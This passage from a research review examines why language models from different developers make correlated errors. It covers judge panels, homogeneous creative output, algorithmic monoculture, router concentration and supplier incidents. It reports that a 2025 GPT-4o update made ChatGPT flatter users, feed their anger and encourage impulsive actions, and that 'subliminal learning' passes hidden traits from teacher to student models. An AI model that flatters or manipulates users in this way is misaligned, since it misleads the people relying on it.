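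On the same two leaderboards, allowing for difficulty made the correlations much smaller. Some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This does not rule out a shared-model effect, because the estimates of difficulty came from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same falsehood, a question about it looks hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by analysing OpenAI's models alone. Hardly any correlation was left, although these models presumably have a lot in common. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of agreement look independent. The estimated size of the shared-model effect therefore depends on how much of the agreement researchers attribute to the questions.

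One way to reduce this problem is to measure difficulty without models, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) does. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the paper used their majority verdict as the right answer and their disagreement as the measure of difficulty.

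Kohli then simulated nine independent judges that made the same kinds of errors as the real models at each level of difficulty. Their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the pairs into finer levels.

This is fairly good evidence of a common source, with two reservations. First, sentences that people find easy may still be hard for language models. Second, an "error" here is a disagreement with most of the human raters, so the nine models might share a different idea of what counts as a contradiction. They did overuse that label, which accounted for 51% of the confusions on the pairs that all nine got wrong. A shared reading of the label would still be a shared-model effect, even if it isn't really a mistake.

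A firm can estimate how often its systems will fail together without knowing why, but the cause matters a great deal when it tries to fix the problem. Replacing a model can remove an error that came from training, but it won't help with a question that no model can answer.

### Open-ended answers

Requests for a slogan or a poem have no right answer, so accuracy can't explain similarity between models' answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 such requests taken from real conversations. They compared the answers' embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical.

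When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Randomly paired answers had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but they were mostly about different things. Jiang and colleagues describe this figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline built from pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20%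 and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of all same-request pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data. The answers are therefore more alike than the request alone would make them, but by much less than the comparison with random pairs implied.

Direct counts of ideas are easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for metaphors about time and had another model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The figure was 90.2% in the answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 older models. Eighty river metaphors among a hundred posts about time on a forum of agents would therefore not be enough to show that the first poster had influenced the rest.

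Outputs about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team measured how often people do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but did not use it as a baseline, because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Different instructions can weaken the effect somewhat. When the model was told to act as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of answers with a clear idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance. Owners who give their agents unusual characters may therefore get more varied writing but not many more ideas.

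### How a better shared model can make a group worse

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that this can lower the quality of a group's decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each member used before. The loss can occur in ordinary conditions, whereas the usual worry is that the decision-makers will all fail together when conditions change.

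In the basic model, two firms hire one person each. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own reviewer or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and the second takes the best remaining candidate on its own list.

A small example uses one of the ranking models they study. Of three candidates, one is excellent and the other two are equally mediocre. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order halves the probability of a reviewer's ranking and divides the probability of the algorithm's ranking by 2.25. The reviewer then puts the excellent candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 61%. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring that candidate.

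| | Other firm uses its own reviewer | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own reviewer | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 46.8% | 44.0% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each firm's chance falls from 44.2% to 44.0%. When the shared ranking puts the excellent candidate last, neither firm hires that person. With separate reviewers, the second firm makes its own assessment and often corrects the first firm's mistake.

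The loss in this example is tiny, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's own numerical examples also show small losses. In one, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected gain falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In another, the total gain is about 4% lower. The effect depends on what kind of mistakes the rankings contain. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. In a simulation with 15 candidates, the second firm did better by sharing the first firm's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

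Raghavan has since become more sceptical about the harm, and Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They point out that separate algorithms also make correlated errors, so the alternative is worse than it appears in models that assume independent errors. A shared algorithm can also combine many views. In their simulations, firms did best when all of them used the average of everyone's estimates, slightly worse when each used its own, and worst when all relied on a single estimate. Market pressure may also help, since a firm can gain by finding good candidates that the common algorithm overlooks. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a hiring market where firms receive advice, and concludes that the risk to overall welfare is not grave.

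Critics also fear that the same people will face rejection everywhere. Kim and colleagues tested this with real résumés. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one model's ranking for the same job, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, so using different models helped a lot, but the firms' decisions were still far from independent. Hedden and Raghavan reply that interviews are the wrong thing to count, because with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whichever algorithms the firms use.

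The objection they take most seriously concerns learning. In a further simulation, people repeatedly chose between two options and always picked the one with the better record so far. If everyone saw the same record, a few unlucky early results could lead the whole population to abandon the better option permanently. Groups that kept separate records identified the better option more often. The loss comes from a shared history of results, so it is more like the early lead a song could gain in the music markets than like a shared error. Firms using different models could therefore still have this problem, and firms using the same model could avoid it by keeping separate records.

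### Traits passed on in training

Developers often train one model, called the student, on text that another model has written. The student can learn the other model's mistakes and habits from that text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can also acquire traits that the text never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method used to test subliminal learning. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small Qwen model.

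The researchers found no subliminal learning when teacher and student came from different base models, the trained networks from which developers make later versions. Hidden traits might therefore spread among one company's related models, but subliminal learning is an unlikely reason for Claude and Gemini to make the same mistakes. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, the effect may be weaker or absent when developers train the whole network.

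Ordinary copying has no such limit. If one popular model wrote much of the text that other companies train on, it could shape their models without exchanging messages with them. Its role would be more like a textbook's than an opinion leader's, and its influence would last until the next round of training.

No one knows how much of the similarity between companies' models comes from such copying. Jiang and colleagues mention text written by models and shared sources of data as possible causes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests overlapping internet text, similar training on human ratings and similar architectures. None of these studies separates the causes. Researchers could do so by training many small models from scratch and changing one ingredient at a time.

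### Does mixing providers restore independence?

Most of the evidence suggests that using several different models adds only a little independent judgement. The errors of Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent votes by the formula for correlated opinions. Groups of ten human raters were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across Kohli's three sets of sentences, but this comparison favours people because the right answer was defined as the one most human raters had given.

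Using models from different companies added little to the panel's independence. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. At those rates, nine different models from one company would be equivalent to 2.0 independent votes, and nine from nine companies to 2.2. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made the panel slightly less independent.

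With so few effective votes, a majority does not reliably beat the best member. Kohli's panel scored about the same as its best model on the first set of sentences (72.0% against 71.8%) and lower on the second (77.7% against 84.2%). On the Colombian law test, a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Adding more models may not help, since *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when all pairs of models are equally correlated, a group's error can level off above zero as the group grows.

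A firm could instead choose its models for how differently they behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried this with 38 models from 20 providers. They compared the models' answers to everyday requests with a compression program, which shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. Two answers with similar patterns shrink more when the program compresses them together:

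d(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C is the compressed length. If two answers compress to 400 bytes each and to 500 bytes together, d is 0.25, but if they compress to 700 bytes together, d is 0.75. Tieman and Markou also removed the part of this distance that came only from the answers' length and mix of characters.

Pairs of models that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answer somewhat less often on ten unrelated tests. Differences in meaning predicted these shared errors less well. Tieman and Markou then picked groups of five models for their variety and compared them with equally capable groups. The varied groups' majority votes were wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for the other groups, and right on 72.4%, compared with 71.6%. They think the gain is modest partly because today's models vary so little.

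Mixing models does much more to prevent unanimous errors. The models on Kohli's panel had individual error rates of 28–36% on the sentence pairs, so nine identical copies of any one of them would all have been wrong that often. The mixed panel was unanimously wrong on 5.1% of the pairs, though models that erred independently would almost never have all been wrong at once.

Disagreement within a mixed panel is also a useful warning of error. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but when at least one disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A firm could have a person review the disputed suppliers and accept the unanimous verdicts, expecting about one in eleven of those to be wrong. Nine copies of one model would not provide this warning, because they would always agree.

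## Records of use and failure: how much depends on a few models and routers

The risk that many firms will make the same mistake depends partly on how many use the same model, but nobody has complete records of which models firms use. Some of the most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models from dozens of developers through a single connection. Its customers can switch models easily, so they may follow prices more closely than other buyers, and its figures leave out anyone who buys directly from a developer.

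### The leading model's share

OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. The table shows the most-used model's share of the platform's tokens in three separate weeks.

| Week | Most-used model | Its tokens | All tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 December 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 trillion | 5.4 trillion | 12% |
| 5–11 October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41 trillion | 172 trillion | 24% |
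| Late November 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | about 108 trillion | 250 trillion | about 43% |

The first row and the November total come from OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), and the October figures come from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026). The 108 trillion is an estimate. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* lists the leader at 77.8 trillion tokens in the week to 7 December, 28% fewer than the week before. The rankings omit requests that customers keep private, so the true share may differ somewhat.

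The leader's share more than tripled in a year, but no model led for long. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) lists Tencent's Hy4 preview as the leader in early September. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had overtaken it by October, then lost ground to a variant, V4.1 Flash 1017. Developers held their position better than single models did. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that by 22 November, DeepSeek models had taken first and second place for five weeks in a row.

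Economists often summarize market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

H = Σ pᵢ²

If pᵢ is developer i's share of tokens, H is the chance that two tokens picked at random went through the same developer's models. Its inverse, 1/H, is the number of equally large developers that would give the same H. This is the calculation behind effective sample size, with market shares in place of influence. OpenRouter (2025) published these shares for an earlier week:

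| Developer | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 28.6% | 0.082 |
| Google | 19.6% | 0.038 |
| Anthropic | 13.2% | 0.017 |
| OpenAI | 9.5% | 0.009 |
| Qwen | 5.7% | 0.003 |
| OpenRouter | 5.5% | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek | 5.4% | 0.003 |

The smaller developers added less than 0.01, so H was about 0.16, the same as for about six developers with equal shares. In late November 2026, DeepSeek's two leading models had about 49% of tokens and Tencent's Hy4 flash had about 10%, by the same estimate as before. Including the rest of the top ten, H was at least 0.25, equivalent to at most four developers with equal shares.

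### What a token count leaves out

These shares reflect models' input much more than their output. OpenRouter classifies its customers' access keys by usage pattern, and in November the keys with agent-like usage accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of requests. An agent typically sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step, so input made up 99% of agents' tokens in October. A model with 43% of the tokens could therefore have produced a much smaller or larger share of the answers.

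The ranking by spending is almost the opposite. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 78% of tokens in the last full week of November, but closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. A firm might use a cheap model to summarize ten thousand supplier files and an expensive one to decide which ten suppliers to drop. The cheap model would then process nearly all the tokens, although the expensive one would make all the decisions.

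Even a perfect count of answers would measure only potential reach. A model may produce half of all supplier reports but change few decisions if managers ignore the reports or if any competent model would have written the same thing.

### Shared ancestry

Counting models can also exaggerate their variety, because developers often make a new model by adapting an existing one. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. They linked each adapted model to its parent and found long family lines that differed widely in size and shape. Models in the same family shared more traits than models in different families. The paper describes changes in traits such as licences, supported languages and documentation, which are poor evidence of whether two models make the same mistakes.

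Adapted models also account for a large share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to models fine-tuned from other models, 16% to models given further general training, and 4% to compressed versions, so at least 41% of downloads went to models adapted from others. Downloads are a weak measure of use, though, because one copy may serve a million people and another may never run.

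A common ancestor could greatly increase concentration. Ten models with equal shares have an H of 0.1 and count as ten. If eight of them descend from one ancestor and behave exactly like it, H rises to 0.66 and the ten count as about 1.5. Real descendants differ from one another, so the right number lies between 1.5 and ten. The modest effect of a shared architecture in Kim and colleagues' tests suggests it is well above 1.5.

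### How a router chooses

A customer can leave the choice of model to a router, software that decides which model handles each request. It estimates the quality and cost of each model's answer, then picks the model with the best score. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) writes the aim as maximizing λQ − C, where Q is quality, C is cost and λ is the value the customer places on quality.

Suppose a router always rates one model at 0.81 and another at 0.80, and they cost the same. The first model scores 0.01λ higher on every request, so it gets all the traffic. If the ratings are accurate, it answers about 8,100 of every 10,000 requests correctly, and the second model would have answered about 8,000 correctly. If the second model's price falls by more than 0.01λ per request, the router sends it all the traffic instead.

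Most routers rate models separately for each request, which can spread the traffic. Suppose a router rates the first of two models 0.01 higher on average, and the difference is normally distributed across requests. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the first model gets 58% of requests. If the router barely distinguishes between requests and the standard deviation is 0.005, the first model gets 98%.

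*When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) found that many trained routers resemble the second case. The study used RouterBench, a collection of stored answers and costs from 11 models. As the amount a router could spend was gradually raised, several routers ended up sending nearly every request to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. An ideal router, which is given every model's results in advance and picks the cheapest of those that did best, chose GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of requests.

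This overspending is possible because models often do equally well. On 94.7% of RouterBench requests, at least two models with different prices tied for the best result. Lai and colleagues simulated routers choosing between such models. When the scores contained only random noise, the routers picked the more expensive model half the time. Adding a small bonus for each model's general ability raised this to 79.3%. Shuffling the bonuses among the models brought it back to about half.

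Trained routers had the same weakness. One common type predicts each model's quality by regression. When two models were equally good on a request, it picked the more expensive one 97.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced its scores with each model's average score, the figure was 98.6%. When they kept only the part of the score that varied with the request, the figure fell below 50%. The routers had mostly learned which model was best overall, and they favored it even on requests where another model was equally good.

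### Collapse onto a weak model

A router can also send nearly every request to the weakest model. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters was the correct choice for 79.3% of one set of test requests. Three versions of a router had almost exactly that accuracy because they chose this model nearly every time. Removing the information they had about each request made no difference.

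The loss in accuracy was much greater on harder questions. On a medical exam, the models the router chose answered correctly 39.2% of the time, while a perfect choice among the same models would have given correct answers about 83.3% of the time. The small model had become dominant because it was the most common correct label in the training data, so its large share of the traffic was not evidence that its answers were the best available.

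*LLMRank* and EquiRouter are two attempts to prevent such collapses. *LLMRank* (2025) trains its router to rank the models using readable features of each request. It reports 89.2% of the best achievable score, counting both quality and cost. But in Lai and colleagues' tests on four benchmarks, LLMRank did not match the strongest single model at any budget on three of them.

Lai and colleagues' own router, EquiRouter, is trained on pairs of models to rank the better one higher if their results clearly differ, and the cheaper one higher if they don't. On RouterBench, EquiRouter matched the strongest model's accuracy at 89% of the cost of using that model for everything. The next best router needed 97.5%, and most of the others never reached that accuracy. Across the four benchmarks, EquiRouter needed between 78% and 95% of the cost. The RouterBench figure was still 89% without the rule about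 cheaper models, so most of the improvement must have come from comparing models in pairs and from representing each request in relation to each model.

Preventing collapse may not bring many more models into use. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) finds that two or three well-chosen models come close to the best accuracy that routing by difficulty can achieve. It also finds that routers, such as OpenRouter's automatic router, often send most requests from one source of data to the same model, regardless of difficulty. A router that sent the harder requests to the stronger model was no more accurate than one that assigned requests at random at the same total cost.

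If that last result holds for its own work, a firm worried about shared errors could split its requests at random between two models without losing accuracy compared with routing by difficulty at the same cost.

### Selection without persuasion

A model that a router favours can dominate a platform's output without influencing anyone, much as a taxi driver can get most of a company's calls because of how the dispatcher assigns them. An opinion leader, by contrast, changes what other people think, and the change may last after the leader has gone.

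Removing a model from a firm's router could show whether the model's influence came from use alone or from persuading other agents. New requests would go to other models, so a model that was only used would stop affecting new answers. If it had persuaded other agents and they kept notes, its opinions would persist in their work.

The two can also occur together. When the router picks the model that writes a coordinator's messages, it also determines which model has the chance to persuade every agent that reads them.

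### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Failures can show what depends on a model or a router. A supplier's change that customers didn't choose is a natural experiment, because the customers' own systems stay roughly the same, so a sudden difference in results probably comes from the supplier.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that began rolling out on 24 April 2025 and reached everyone the next day. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

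OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal that rewarded the kinds of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company thinks that together these changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

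The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). The episode lasted about five days.

ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time, and one company changed the manner of its answers within two days. A chain of persuasion could not plausibly have made this change so fast or reversed it so completely. The case is strong evidence that an underlying model can affect many conversations at once, but much weaker evidence about what people did as a result. OpenAI's account describes the flattery but gives neither its frequency before and after the update nor any measure of whether users made different decisions.

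The staggered reversal offered a chance to find out, because free users briefly had the old model while some paying users still had the new one. The two groups differ in many ways, but a researcher with access to the logs could have compared how each group's conversations changed from Monday to Tuesday.

### A gateway that changed the bill

Many companies reach models through a gateway, which passes requests to different providers and translates them into the form each one accepts. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, reports a fault between 4 and 10 July 2026 that affected customers who ran the coding agent Claude Code through Amazon's Bedrock service (LiteLLM, 2026).

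The fault disrupted caching. An agent resends mostly the same text at every step, and the provider charges less for text it has recently processed and kept in a cache. Two versions of LiteLLM moved some instructions within the request, so the provider no longer recognized much of the text that followed. The share of text that came from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and teams' daily spending doubled or tripled for the same work. A corrected version fixed the fault after six days.

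The answers were correct throughout. The fault had a large effect on spending, but a study of only the agents' writing would have found no sign of it. Agents can therefore rely heavily on a gateway even when it has no influence on what they say.

LiteLLM's other incident reports from 2026 describe blocked requests, crashed servers, exposed passwords and broken web pages. Several of these faults lasted about three hours. None of the reports describes a change in the content of answers that got through.

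### Two malicious releases

Attackers have exploited LiteLLM's popularity twice. The package had more than 95 million downloads a month when they attacked on 24 March 2026, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026). They published two versions that stole passwords and access keys from computers running them.

Reports differ on how long these versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, while the health service alert *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives times three hours apart. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image specifies exact package versions and so did not include the new ones.

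OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) estimates that the attack exposed over 2,500 organizations and 434,000 software pipelines. Corgea (2026), a security company, cautions that these figures are reconstructions of who was exposed and do not show that attackers used every stolen key. They measure only potential reach, as a follower count does. Many of the organizations had probably been exposed earlier through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM relied on.

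LiteLLM was compromised again on 21 October, when its own release system built, signed and published a version containing malware that stole credentials and could run further code. The company withdrew the version the same day, but customers who had installed it still had to replace their credentials because withdrawing a package does not recover stolen keys. By contrast, the effects of the GPT-4o update ended for each user as soon as the old model returned.

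Neither attack is known to have altered any model's output. An attacker who could run code on a gateway might well be able to do so, and might change the answers reaching every agent behind it at once. The agents would have no reason to suspect that the answers had not come from the model.

### What financial authorities can see

Generative AI depends on a small number of firms for specialized chips, cloud computing and trained models. Financial Stability Board (2025), a report by an international body that monitors the financial system, lists three concerns about this reliance: how critical a supplier is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily a bank could switch to another supplier. The Board warns in the report that the reliance "can create vulnerabilities if there are few alternatives available", as quoted in Investment Executive's *As AI takes off regulators struggle to keep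 up*.

Substitution deserves the most attention of the three. In the star experiment, the person at the centre was powerful because the others had no other source. OpenRouter's customers abandoned leading models within weeks, so even a 43% share may give a developer little power over them. A bank that has spent a year testing one model for loan decisions could be far more dependent on that model, even if it has a tiny market share.

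The Board's concern has since widened. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about the most advanced models, especially their effect on cyber risk. In the letter, summarized in Financial Stability Board (2026), he called on financial institutions to make sure that they can recover from attacks and that their critical suppliers are resilient. Such preparations would be useful in events like the two attacks on LiteLLM that year.

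The authorities have little data on how likely these warnings are to come true. In October 2025, regulators were still at an "early stage" of tracking AI's risks to the financial system, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). The Financial Stability Board says that limited data and rapid changes in AI systems make it particularly hard to monitor dependence on outside suppliers and correlations between markets. Regulators would need to know about both to judge whether many banks could make the same mistake at once.

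Banks could produce some of the missing evidence. Each could send a random tenth of its loan applications to a second model and record how often the final decision would differ. This would measure how much the bank's decisions depend on its usual model, which counts of tokens or customers cannot show. A regulator that gave several banks the same test applications could also see whether banks that share a model reject the same people.
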